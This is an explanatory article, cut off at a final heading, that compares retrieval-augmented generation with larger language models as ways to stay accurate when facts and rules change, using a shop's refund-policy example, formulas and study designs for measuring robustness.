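# Retrieval versus model size: which keeps language models reliable when the data change?

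## What do retrieval, distribution shift and scaling mean here?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training on a huge body of text sets the network's parameters, or weights, the adjustable numbers that hold whatever the model has learned about the world. That text contains little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff, but the world keeps changing. To get better answers, developers can train a larger model. They can also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches an outside store for relevant text and adds it to the model's input before it answers. Which approach copes better with change depends a lot on what has changed.

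An online shop has a support assistant built on a language model. The shop used to give refunds up to 30 days after purchase, but in June it extends the limit to 60 days. A customer then asks for a refund on day 45. The same request would have been refused in May but should now be granted. An assistant that works closed-book, from its weights alone, will keep refusing if its training text contained the old rule. If that text never included the shop's rule, the assistant can only guess from what shops usually do. An assistant with retrieval looks up the policy page and finds the 60-day limit, provided that someone has updated the page and the search finds it.

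### From stored text to answer

A RAG system has a retriever, which selects stored items, and a generator, the language model that reads them and answers. The system that gave the method its name is still a good example, although its generator has 400 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards.

Before anyone asks a question, someone assembles the collection, which is the store of documents to search, and cuts it into short passages. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. The shop would have a few hundred passages from its policy pages and manuals. A separate small network, the encoder, then converts each passage into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Texts on related subjects get similar lists.

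When the customer's question arrives, an encoder converts it into a list of numbers as long as each passage's list. The retriever scores each passage by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A higher total means a closer match. Doing this exactly for 21 million passages is slow, so Lewis and colleagues used an approximate search. (Older retrievers count shared words instead of using embeddings, and this did better on one of the paper's tasks, checking claims about named people and things.) The retriever then keeps the k best passages, here five or ten. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Sharma, 2025) describes optional steps, such as rewording the question before the search and re-ranking the results after it. Finally, the system joins the passages to the question in a single prompt, and the generator writes the answer.

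Lewis and colleagues had the generator consider each passage separately and then combined the results. With x for the question, y for an answer and z for a passage:

P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z), summed over the top k passages

P(z | x) is the weight that the retriever gives a passage, and P(y | x, z) is the probability of the answer once the generator has read that passage. Suppose the retriever gives the new policy page a weight of 0.7 and a forgotten help page with the 30-day limit a weight of 0.3, and that 95% of the time the generator follows the page it reads. The probability of a correct "yes" is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.68. Many current systems drop the sum and put all the passages into one prompt, but the retriever can still favour the wrong page and the generator can still disregard the right one.

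Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) encountered the second problem in *REALM*. After training, they replaced the system's copy of Wikipedia with a newer one, and some of its answers changed to match. But when asked to fill in the name of the British prime minister, the model produced "Thatcher" with either version, perhaps because her name is so frequent in Wikipedia. Researchers can isolate this kind of failure by giving the generator the right evidence directly, which is called oracle retrieval.

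### Documents and cases

The store can also be a case library, which holds past decisions instead of documents. The shop could keep its old support tickets, each with the customer's situation, the employee's decision and usually the outcome, and have the assistant look up similar tickets before it decides. A policy page provides a fact, such as the 60-day limit, while a ticket provides an example of a decision. In one ticket, a customer asked on day 45, an employee refused, the customer complained, and a manager upheld the refusal. The ticket may not include the rule behind the refusal.

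Reasoning from cases is much older than language models. The standard cycle, which dates back to *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994), is to retrieve similar cases, reuse their solution, revise it to fit, and retain the result as a new case. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) states the underlying assumption that similar problems tend to have similar solutions.

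Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, built a language-model agent along these lines. A case in their system is a triple of a situation s, an action a and a reward r, the reward being a score for how the action turned out. The agent draws a case c from its memory M with probability μ(c | s, M), the language model chooses an action after reading it, and the agent stores the new triple. The language model's own weights never change. The chance of a given action is then

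π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c), summed over the cases in memory

which is the RAG formula again, with cases where the passages were.

The document collection is easier to keep current than the case library. When the refund rule changes, an employee can update the documents by editing one page. The case library, however, may hold thousands of stale cases, such as refusals from days 31 to 60 that were right when an employee recorded them but are wrong now. The update rule in *Memento* only adds cases, and the triple has no date. The agent learns from rewards which cases to draw, so a case that keeps leading to bad outcomes can lose weight, but only after someone has suffered those outcomes. Hatalis and colleagues define a case to include metadata such as time markers, which would at least let the shop filter out tickets from before June.

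A case can also mislead when no rule has changed. In a precedent mismatch, an old case looks a lot like the current request but calls for a different decision. For example, an old ticket may record a refund on day 45 because the blender was faulty, while today's customer simply went off the colour.

Papers draw the line between documents and cases in slightly different places. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) contrast RAG, which traditionally searches static knowledge that someone else maintains, with agent memory, which builds up from an agent's own actions and the feedback on them. They also acknowledge that newer systems increasingly combine the two. When rules change, whether a stored item states the rule or records a decision made under it probably matters more than what the system is called.

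### Kinds of change

Let x now stand for everything the assistant receives, meaning the message and the order record, and y for the right decision. P(x) describes how often each kind of request occurs, and P(y | x) describes which decision is right for a given request. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was built on and the data it now receives. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) classify it by which of these quantities changes.

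In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose the shop opens in Mexico and a third of its messages now arrive in Spanish, but the limit is still 30 days. A request on day 45 should be refused in either language. The assistant may handle the unfamiliar input badly, but what it learned about the rule is still true.

In concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes. The June extension is an example: the probability that "refund" is the right decision on day 45 goes from 0 to 1. Requests before day 31 or after day 60 keep their old answers. If a fifth of all requests fall in between, an assistant that applied the old rule flawlessly drops from 100% to 80% accuracy overnight, however fluent its Spanish. (Yang and colleagues add label shift, in which the overall share of refunds and refusals changes while the requests behind each look the same as before.)

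Real changes often shift both P(x) and P(y | x). Once the shop advertises the 60-day limit, for example, more people will write on day 50. The share of messages affected by the new limit then grows from a fifth to perhaps a third, and the assistant with the old rule does even worse.

Both kinds of shift are differences between a "before" and an "after". Non-stationarity is continuing change, in which P(x) or P(y | x) depends on the date. It can be gradual, abrupt or recurring. Suppose the shop switches to 60 days every November and back to 30 every February. Each period under one rule is a regime, during which the relation between situations and good decisions stays roughly constant. Recurring regimes make a case library harder to maintain, because December's tickets become outdated in February and correct again the following November.

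### What a larger model adds

Scaling means increasing a model's parameters, its training tokens (the words and word pieces it learns from) or its compute (the amount of arithmetic used in training). Developers usually increase all three together. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues attribute the benefit of extra parameters to the model doing more computation and memorising more of its training text.

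More computation could plausibly help with the Spanish messages, or with a refund request that involves a gift card, a partial return and a missing receipt. More memorisation helps only with what the training text contains. If that text ends in May, a model ten times the size will memorise the 30-day rule more firmly. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model trained before 2023 that is asked which football team Messi plays for. It may rate Paris Saint-Germain as likelier than Inter Miami. Adding parameters would not correct this, because the transfer happened after the text was collected.

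The newest model is often both larger and trained on later text, so a gain from one release to the next may come as much from the later text as from the larger size. Developers can also train an existing model further on recent text without enlarging it. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes such updates as expensive, because the knowledge is implicit in the weights, and adds that it is hard to trace where a given piece of knowledge came from. Retrieval requires time for the search, a longer input for the model to process and storage for the index, according to *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026). A developer can combine a very large model with retrieval, so choosing between them means deciding where to spend the next unit of money or computing power.

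### Level and decline

Level is accuracy at one moment, and decline is how much accuracy falls as the data change. Suppose assistant A handles 90% of requests correctly in May and 70% in July, after the rule change, while assistant B goes from 80% to 60%. A has the higher level in both months, and both decline by 20 points. A shop choosing between the two should take A, but a researcher would learn that A's design protects against change no better than B's. A third assistant, C, declines by only 2 points, from 75% to 73%, so it is the worst of the three in May and the best in July.

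A decline can also be small because accuracy was already low. An assistant that gets 10% of requests right cannot lose 20 points. A robustness gain is how much smaller the decline is with an intervention than without it, so it should be reported alongside the accuracy levels used to calculate it.

A small experiment by Lewis and colleagues separates the two quantities. They listed 82 world leaders whose posts changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the same trained model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" using a Wikipedia index from each date.

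| Wikipedia index | Correct on 2016 leaders | Correct on 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

With the 2016 index left in place, accuracy falls from 70% to 4% as the correct answers change. When a new index replaces the old one, accuracy falls only to 68%, without any retraining. The 66-point drop is close to a worst case because every question was chosen for having a changed answer, and an ordinary mix of questions would show a smaller drop. The result is good evidence that a fresh index beats a stale one, but it is no evidence about retrieval versus model size, because the test included no closed-book models, large or small.

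### Where retrieval-augmented models came from

The systems that later work builds on appeared within about two years. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced kNN-LM, which looks up stored contexts similar to the current one and blends the words that followed them into the model's own prediction. Their Wikipedia-trained model had a perplexity of 34.84 on books (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better). Adding a datastore of books reduced that to 20.47 without retraining, still well above the 11.89 of a model trained on books. In early 2020, Guu and colleagues trained a retriever together with a language model, favouring documents that improved its predictions of missing words. Within months, Lewis and colleagues extended retrieval to free-form generation under the name RAG. Borgeaud and colleagues then built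 RETRO, which used a datastore of 2 trillion tokens, and reported results comparable to those of far larger models. After that, many developers stopped building special architectures and attached a search step to existing models instead. Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recount this change in a position paper, *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, and argue that retrieval-augmented models should replace purely parametric ones, which rely on their weights alone. One of their main reasons is that a developer can fit the model to a new field or date by adding or removing data in the datastore, without retraining. They also acknowledge that irrelevant text can throw such models off, and that the gains had so far come mostly in knowledge-heavy tasks such as question answering.

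## Why could retrieval help when the data change, and which changes defeat it?

Asai and colleagues favour retrieval partly because a developer can edit the store without retraining, which is expensive and can make a model lose abilities it had before. However, an edit to the store changes the answer only if several other things go right. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Someone can update the store without training, and does so.
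2. The retriever finds the updated item.
3. The generator follows it.
4. The item still applies to the request at hand.

If each of the four premises holds 90% of the time when the earlier ones hold, all four hold only 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Asai and colleagues acknowledge problems with both finding the right text and following it. Retrievers search for text that resembles the question, which may not be the text that helps, and models still make statements that the retrieved text in their prompt does not support.

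A closed-book model avoids these problems but has no source for anything later than its training text. A numerical forecasting experiment illustrates how much a missing record can matter. In *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) gave six trained neural networks only the last 12 readings of series whose cycles were longer than that. On four of seven datasets, copying the latest full cycle from the record had 8% to 44% less squared error than the networks. On the same four, a general-purpose pretrained forecaster did 22% to 50% worse than the networks, because its broad training included nothing about these series. On the other three datasets, where the cycles were weak or differed between series, copying did 4% to 25% worse than the networks. These tests involved no change of rule, so they support only the idea that a record can supply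 information that general training lacks.

### Which premise each change attacks

When the shop opens in Mexico, the refund page stays correct, but the retriever may fail to match a Spanish message to an English page. Covariate shift therefore mainly makes the right item harder to find, though it can also leave the library with nothing close to the customer's question. For the first customer who returns a gift-card purchase, the retriever will pick the nearest ticket in the library, perhaps one about a cash refund, whether or not it applies.

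Concept shift harms the two kinds of store differently. Once someone has updated a document collection and removed older copies, the main remaining risk is that the generator keeps using what it learned in training, as REALM did with "Thatcher".

In a case library, the retriever easily finds the refusals from May because they match the request in every detail, and the generator may follow them closely. The only mistake is assuming that they still apply, so a better retriever or generator may not help at all. The harm can be large. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) reports a pass rate of 76% with clean retrieved context and 6% when the context includes harmful stale items.

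With recurring regimes, the fourth premise fails and later holds again, so deleting outdated cases has a cost too.

### How a stored neighbour moves a prediction

In kNN-LM, the system that Khandelwal and colleagues built, retrieved items enter the prediction through a formula instead of a prompt, which makes their influence easy to calculate:

p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x)

Here x is the text so far and y is a candidate for the next word. p_LM is the language model's prediction, p_kNN is the prediction from the stored neighbours, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share given to p_kNN. Each neighbour adds a weight of exp(−d) to the word that followed it in the stored text, where d is the neighbour's distance from x. The system then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

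For example, suppose a model continues the text "Customers may return goods within" with the old number, "30", with probability 0.90 and the new number, "60", with probability 0.10. The search finds one neighbour at distance 1, which continued with "60", and two at distance 2, one of which continued with "60" and the other with "30". Their weights are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.14, so p_kNN gives "60" a probability of 0.79. With λ = 0.25, the mixture gives "60" a probability of 0.27, so "30" remains more likely. Raising λ to 0.65 increases the probability of "60" to 0.55, which makes it the more likely continuation.

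Khandelwal and colleagues found that a λ (the weight on retrieved neighbours) of 0.25 worked best when the store held the same text as the training data, and 0.65 when they moved the model to a new kind of text. A developer who tunes λ before a change may therefore set it too low for the questions whose answers later change. But if λ is high, stale neighbours can override a model that has the right answer.

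A single λ also treats good and bad neighbours alike. Biau and Boyer (2026), in *A Note on k-NN Gating in RAG*, let it vary with the query. If the system must choose between the model and the neighbours, their optimal rule is to use the neighbours when

ℓ_r(x) + ζ(1 − w(x)) < ℓ_LM(x)

where ℓ_r and ℓ_LM are the expected losses of the neighbours' prediction and the model's. The trust weight w(x) is the average of exp(−distance²) over the neighbours, so it is close to 1 when they are close to the query, and ζ sets the penalty for distant ones.

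Biau and Boyer tested such a gate under covariate shift by adding random noise to images of handwritten digits while leaving the stored images clean.

| System | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 93% | 32% |
| Neighbours alone | 94% | 39% |
| Gated mixture | 95% | 44% |

The gated mixture lost 51 points, while the model alone lost 61. This comparison somewhat overstates how much retrieval improves robustness, because the model was a simple classifier, deliberately weakened by randomising 30% of its training labels.

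This protection does not work against concept shift. The trust weight depends only on distance, so a May refusal of a day-45 request gets full trust for a day-45 request in July, even if the rule has changed since. The loss ℓ_r would reveal the problem, but calculating it requires the right answers under the current rule. Biau and Boyer suggest choosing ζ with a held-out part of the memory, but after a rule change that part also contains old decisions.

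### How far back to search

Old cases add data, which reduces random error (variance). They may also follow an old rule, which adds systematic error (bias). Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, analyse this trade-off for a learner that uses the r most recent examples. Leaving out constants, its error is at most

√(ν/r) + rΔ

where ν measures how flexible the set of possible rules is and Δ is the most that the distribution can change from one example to the next. The first term shrinks as the learner looks further back, and the second grows. With ν = 1 and Δ = 0.001, the sum is smallest at about 63 examples. If the drift is eight times as fast, the best window shrinks to about 16 examples and the smallest possible sum doubles, from 0.19 to 0.38.

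Earlier methods required knowing Δ in advance, which is rarely possible. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm compares the latest r examples with the latest 2r. It keeps doubling the window while the two samples agree to within random noise, and stops when they differ by more. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best that any window could guarantee. But every window ends today, so the algorithm cannot use last winter's cases without also including the autumn's.

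An abrupt rule change is simple enough to calculate in full. Let the shop's library hold 1,000 tickets about returns between day 31 and day 60, all of them refusals. After the change, employees grant 20 such requests a day and add the tickets to the library. For each new request, the assistant draws five equally similar tickets at random and follows the majority. If new tickets make up a share s of the library, the chance that at least three of the five are new is

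10s³(1 − s)² + 5s⁴(1 − s) + s⁵

The last three columns of the table give the chance that the new rule wins when the assistant draws one, five or fifteen tickets. They treat the draws as independent, which is very nearly true for a library of this size.

| Days since the change | New tickets | Share of library | One ticket | Five tickets | Fifteen tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 1/6 | 17% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
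| 50 | 1,000 | 1/2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 2/3 | 67% | 79% | 91% |

Ten days after the change, the assistant still refuses more than 96% of the customers who should get a refund. It takes until about day 215 for the assistant to follow the new rule 95% of the time. Drawing more tickets reduces the variance, which helps after day 50 but hurts before then, when most of the library is wrong.

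The real situation could be worse than this example, in which employees decide the new requests. If the assistant's own decisions went into the library uncorrected, most of the tickets from day 10 would be refusals.

Disagreement among the retrieved tickets could serve as a warning. *When to Trust Memory* (2026) describes a forecasting system that relies more on retrieved records when they resemble the present and their outcomes agree. In the shop's library, this check would work well on day 50, when all five tickets agree only 6% of the time. On day 10, however, all five are old refusals in 40% of draws, so they would often agree on the wrong decision.

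### What a date filter changes and what it costs

If the shop knows when the rule changed, it can exclude every earlier ticket. The new rule then wins every time once the library has five new tickets, which happens on the first day. If the shop does not know the date, it can limit the search to the last 30 days. If the old tickets also arrived at 20 a day, the window on day 10 contains 200 new tickets and 400 old ones, and the new rule wins 21% of the time. This rises to 79% on day 20 and 100% on day 30. With the unfiltered library, the new rule wins 14% of the time on day 20 and 28% on day 30.

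The filter also discards useful data. A 30-day window holds 600 tickets, so a type of request that makes up one in 200 tickets will appear only about three times. The assistant must then decide based on fewer tickets or include less similar ones.

Instead of a strict cut-off, a retriever can mix similarity with age. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses the score

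0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age in days / 14)

An item from today gets 0.30 for recency and one from 60 days ago gets 0.015, so the older item needs a similarity about 0.41 higher to rank first. The 14-day half-life may suit news, but facts go out of date at different speeds. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives a clinical example in which a treatment record has a shelf life of 98 days, while a genetic result stays valid permanently. Similarly, the shop's blender manual stays valid longer than its refund rule.

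Sorting by date alone can be worse than not filtering. In *When Old Facts Return* (2026), a test with 130 questions about changed facts, sorting by date cut outdated answers from 36% to under 1%. But the system attempted only 72 questions, and its accuracy fell from 62% to 51%. The suggested explanation is that recent statements about other subjects pushed out the latest statement about the right one.

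The harm is greatest when an old regime returns. If the shop goes back to the 30-day limit on day 100, refusals become correct again. The table shows how often a majority of five tickets then gives the right answer.

| Tickets searched | On the day of return | 10 days later | 30 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21% | 28% | 40% |
| Only those since the first change | 0% | 0.7% | 8% |
| Last 30 days | 0% | 21% | 100% |
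| Only those decided under the current rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Keeping every ticket works better at first, but the 30-day window does better within a few weeks. Searching only the tickets decided under the current rule works best, but someone must record which rule each ticket followed and know which rule is in force.

Experiments on artificial data streams show the same pattern. *Recall or Relearn?* (2026) tested a model that makes predictions from labelled rows of data in its input. Just after an old rule returned, the model was right 17% to 51% of the time with the most recent rows, and at least 99% of the time with stored rows from that rule's earlier period. But the stored rows had to be cleanly separated by rule. In another test, stored segments of 500 rows gave a gain of 3.1 points over starting afresh. Shifting the segment boundaries by 200 rows, so that some segments mixed two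 rules, turned this into a loss of 3.7 points. The model needed anywhere from 50 to more than 1,000 rows to relearn a rule, and stored rows help little when relearning is quick.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Online Learning for Concept Drift Adaptation*, Du (2025) trained a small neural network on real data, pairing each new example with similar past ones retrieved from memory. Final accuracy rose from 69% to 74% on electricity use, which has strong recurring patterns, but did not improve on noisy flight-delay data. Limiting the age of retrieved examples made no difference in a single run on electricity prices, perhaps because the memory was already discarding its oldest entries.

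A compromise is to remove only the old cases that conflict with recent ones. *SAM-kNN Regressor for Online Learning in Water Distribution Networks* (2022) combines a window of recent cases with a long-term store of older cases that do not contradict them, and uses whichever has been most accurate lately. In the shop, this would keep May's tickets about faulty blenders but drop the refusals from days 31 to 60, which would then be missing if the old limit came back.

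### What formal analyses say about the error

Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning*, treat retrieved items as noisy worked examples in the prompt. Each example has an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and a label y = x·β + noise, where β stands for the rule that the model must infer. The prompt contains m ordinary examples and n retrieved ones, whose inputs are close to the query. For a simplified one-layer transformer, and apart from noise that no method could predict, the error is of the order

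dmσ²/(m + n)² + d²nσ_rag²/(m + n)² + ‖β‖² [d/m + d²(n/(m + n))²]

where σ² and σ_rag² are the amounts of noise in the ordinary and the retrieved labels, and ‖β‖² is the squared size of β. The first two terms are variance, and they fade as n grows. The last term is bias, which rises towards a ceiling as retrieved examples crowd out the ordinary ones. There is therefore a best number of retrieved examples, beyond which more of them increase the error. If labels also get noisier with distance from the query, the variance can grow as well.

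In question-answering tests with two retrieval-augmented models, Guo and colleagues found that the first few retrieved training examples raised accuracy and later ones lowered it. Adding more Wikipedia passages raised accuracy slowly but steadily. The data in these tests did not change over time, and several of the theory's assumptions fail under concept shift.

The most important assumption is that retrieved labels follow the same coefficients β as the query. After a rule change, old labels follow β_old while the right answer follows β_new. The labels of a query x's neighbours then all have roughly the same extra error, x·(β_old − β_new). Averaging n neighbours divides the variance of the noise by n but doesn't reduce this error. If old tickets imply a limit of 30 days and the right limit is now 60, averaging a thousand of them still gives an answer close to 30.

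This also breaks the assumption that errors in the retrieved labels are independent and cancel out on average, because stale labels are all wrong in the same direction. Finally, part of the analysis assumes that items closer to the query are more likely to be correct. But a day-45 refusal from May is the wrong answer to a day-45 request in July, even though it is closer to that request than a day-38 refund from last week.

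The retrieval model in *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation* (2024) also assumes that retrieved examples share the query's rule, and Biau and Boyer's main theorem assumes that the memory and the queries come from the same distribution. These results describe how retrieval handles noise while the rule stays the same, but they give no guarantee after the rule changes.

Biau and Boyer's appendix does allow the two to differ. If a share ρ of the stored labels near the query comes from some other rule, then with a very large memory the gap between the neighbours' prediction and the truth is at most

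(1 − ρ)δ_geom + ρδ_sem

Here δ_geom is how much the right answer differs between the query and its nearest stored point, and δ_sem is how far the wrong labels are from the right answer. Adding cases that fill empty regions of the store reduces δ_geom, but it reduces ρ only if those cases follow the current rule.

Cakiroglu and colleagues derive a similar bound for a system that looks up the current state in a record and predicts what followed it on average. Its expected squared error is at most

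R + 4B² · D + 4B² · U

where R is the error of the best possible prediction from that state and B is the largest size an outcome can have. D is the average change in what follows each state, and U is the share of states missing from the record. Concept shift increases D, and covariate shift can increase U.

In the shop example, a refund is +1 and a refusal is −1, so B = 1 and a wrong decision has a squared error of 4. If the right decision is otherwise certain, R is zero. The June change reverses the decision for a fifth of requests, so D is 0.2 and the middle term is 0.8. This equals the error from applying the old tickets, because a fifth of decisions are then wrong, each with a squared error of 4. If another 5% of requests are of a kind missing from the library, the last term adds at most 0.2.

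A developer can estimate U without knowing any outcomes, by counting how many new states are missing from the record. D is harder because it depends on outcomes under the new rule. Cakiroglu and colleagues used a statistical test for trends as a stand-in for D and combined it with the missing share to predict whether retrieval would help on a new dataset. Their predictions were right in 76% of cases, compared with 69% for always guessing the more common result, but the difference could be due to chance.

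## How can the effect of retrieval be compared fairly with that of a larger model?

The formulas above describe only when old records should help. To decide whether the shop should spend its money on a search step or a larger model, someone has to measure both under the same conditions, before and after the data change.

### The ideal experiment

A fair comparison uses a small and a large model that differ only in size, each run closed-book and with retrieval. All four systems answer one set of requests from May, when the refund limit is 30 days, and one from July, when it is 60, which gives eight accuracy scores.

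Medical researchers call this crossing of two treatments a factorial design. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) analyses trials in which each patient gets treatment A, treatment B, both or neither, and every patient's result counts towards the estimates for both treatments. The design also shows whether the treatments interact, as retrieval and model size might. A large model might need retrieval less than a small one because it has memorised more, or benefit from it more because it reads better.

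We can't tell from the eight accuracies alone whether the rule change caused a decline, because July's customers may write more confusing messages. The experiment therefore needs a control group of requests that the rule change doesn't affect, such as those made within 30 days of purchase, which get a refund under either rule. A simulation allows a closer match. In *When Nothing Announces the Change*, Ren and Zhang (2026) run each task in two copies of the same simulated apps and alter only one copy.

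Economists then use a difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts the movement of the control group from the movement of the affected group:

D = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

A is accuracy on affected requests and C is accuracy on control requests, with 1 for before the change and 2 for after it. Suppose the accuracy of an assistant with a case library falls from 70% to 65% on affected requests, but rises from 70% to 80% on control requests over the same weeks because the library is gaining cases. D, the change in A minus the change in C, is then −5 − 10 = −15, so the rule change lowered accuracy by 15 points, not 5.

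This reading depends on two assumptions described in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022). The first is that both groups would have moved in parallel without the change. The second is that the change had no effect before it happened, which would be false if employees had heard of the new limit in May and started granting refunds early. Researchers often check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand, but Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often miss real differences.

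### A worked example

The accuracies in this table are invented.

| System | Before | After | Decline in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, closed-book | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| Small with retrieval | 70% | 62% | 8 |
| Large, closed-book | 72% | 58% | 14 |
| Large with retrieval | 78% | 70% | 8 |

A robustness gain is a reduction in decline, so it is also a difference between differences. Retrieval reduces the decline by 7 points for the small model (15 − 8) and by 6 for the large one (14 − 8). Using the larger model reduces it by 1 point without retrieval (15 − 14) and by 0 with retrieval (8 − 8). Doing both reduces it by 7 points, the same as adding retrieval to the small model.

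Before the change, the large closed-book model has the second-highest accuracy, 2 points above the small model with retrieval. But its decline is the third smallest, and after the change it is 4 points below the small model with retrieval. The two systems with retrieval decline equally, but the large one is 8 points more accurate both before and after the change.

A control group could change these conclusions. Suppose accuracy on control requests also fell, by 3 points for the small closed-book model, 2 for the large one and 1 for each system with retrieval. Subtracting these declines leaves 12 points for both closed-book models and 7 for both systems with retrieval. Size then has no benefit, and retrieval reduces the decline by 5 points at either size.

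Such gains are hard to measure precisely. If each accuracy in the table came from 1,000 separate requests, the small model's 7-point gain would have a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, because it combines the errors in four accuracies. We would need nearly 70,000 requests per accuracy to distinguish it from the large model's 6-point gain. Walter and Belo note that factorial trials often have too few patients to detect interactions. Giving every system the same requests helps, because an unusually hard batch then lowers all the accuracies together.

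### Why percentage points can mislead

The closed-book models lose 15 and 14 points from starting accuracies of 60% and 72%, so whether size helped depends on how one measures the loss. The table uses the same invented accuracies. Odds are the number of correct answers per wrong answer.

| System | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost | Increase in errors | Odds after ÷ odds before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
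| Small, closed-book | 15 | 25% | 38% | 0.55 |
| Small with retrieval | 8 | 11% | 27% | 0.70 |
| Large, closed-book | 14 | 19% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Large with retrieval | 8 | 10% | 36% | 0.66 |

The large closed-book model loses a smaller share of its correct answers than the small one, but its errors grow by more. The two models decline almost equally when the change is measured in odds. Retrieval reduces the loss on all four measures, at both sizes.

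In *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if a change of scale removes it. Here, the large closed-book model beats the small model with retrieval before the data change and loses to it afterwards. This reversal remains on any scale that rises with accuracy. If the samples are big enough to rule out chance, it is more convincing than a small difference in how much the two models' accuracy falls.

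Control groups have the same difficulty. Suppose accuracy on control requests falls from 90% to 85%, while the affected requests started at 60%. If the background trend lowers accuracy by 5 points in both groups, the affected requests would have fallen to 55% without any rule change. If it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor in both groups, they would have fallen to 49%. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, show that the choice of scale does not matter when the change is assigned at random, or in a few other cases, such as when accuracy would have stayed the same without the change. In a simulation, researchers can pick at random which rules to change. They cannot do this with real changes, but they can at least choose control requests with a similar starting accuracy.

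### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a correction for unequal starting levels. In their example, one image classifier falls from 80% to 75% on a shifted test and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly ahead, but a model that starts at 90% should be further ahead than that. Effective robustness therefore compares a model f with what one would expect from its starting accuracy:

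ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β predicts the second from the first. Taori and colleagues fitted β to 78 standard models that had no special protection against shift. The relation is close to a straight line after converting each accuracy x to its logit, ln(x/(1 − x)), which is the logarithm of the odds:

logit β(x) = w · logit(x) + b

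In the invented example, the line through the two closed-book models has w = 0.97 and b = −0.59. It predicts that a closed-book model starting at 70% would end at 56%. The small model with retrieval ends at 62%, so its effective robustness is about 6 points. The large model with retrieval ends at 70%, compared with a prediction of 65%, so its effective robustness is about 5 points. A line can always be drawn exactly through two points, so a real study would need many closed-book models of different sizes to fit β.

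An intervention can raise ρ while lowering accuracy on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, which is how much the intervention raises accuracy on the shifted test. A useful intervention should score above zero on both measures. Retrieval's relative robustness here is 17 points for the small model and 12 for the large one.

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to more than 350 models. Among fine-tuned versions of two older model families, BERT and GPT-2, size did not correlate strongly with effective robustness. The tests changed the kind of text, for example from Wikipedia to product reviews, and gave the models the passage along with the question. The result is therefore little evidence of how models handle facts that change.

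The correction can mislead when systems have learned from different data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared image models trained on two different datasets. When the ordinary test came from one dataset, models trained on the other looked more robust, and swapping the test reversed the result. A model does relatively badly on a test unlike its training data, so β predicts a low accuracy after the shift, which the model easily beats. Shi and colleagues instead predict from accuracy on two ordinary tests, x and y, one for each dataset:

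logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

In one comparison, this shrank an apparent advantage of 3.9 points to 0.6. A retrieval collection is also extra data, so the test before the data change should probably include both questions covered by the model's training text and questions covered by the collection.

### A checklist of controls

Good arithmetic cannot rescue an experiment that gives one side an advantage. The table lists the most common problems.

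| Problem | Side it tends to favour | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The collection holds newer text than the model's training data | Retrieval | Add a run with a collection frozen at the knowledge cutoff |
| The models differ in cutoff or training recipe | The better-trained or more recent model | Use the same training text and recipe at both sizes |
| The comparison leaves out the index, storage and longer prompts | Retrieval | Compare at equal budgets, or by cost per correct answer |
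| Search finds pages from after the event | Retrieval | Use date-limited search over frozen copies of pages |
| The model's training text contains the outcome | The larger model | Ask about events after its release, or mask names and dates |
| The study never runs the model without retrieval | Retrieval | Run every model closed-book as well |
| Search errors and reading errors look alike | Neither, but the cause stays hidden | Add oracle retrieval |
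| The test covers one period or one rule change | Whichever side is lucky | Repeat over several separate periods and changes |

### Newer text and different training

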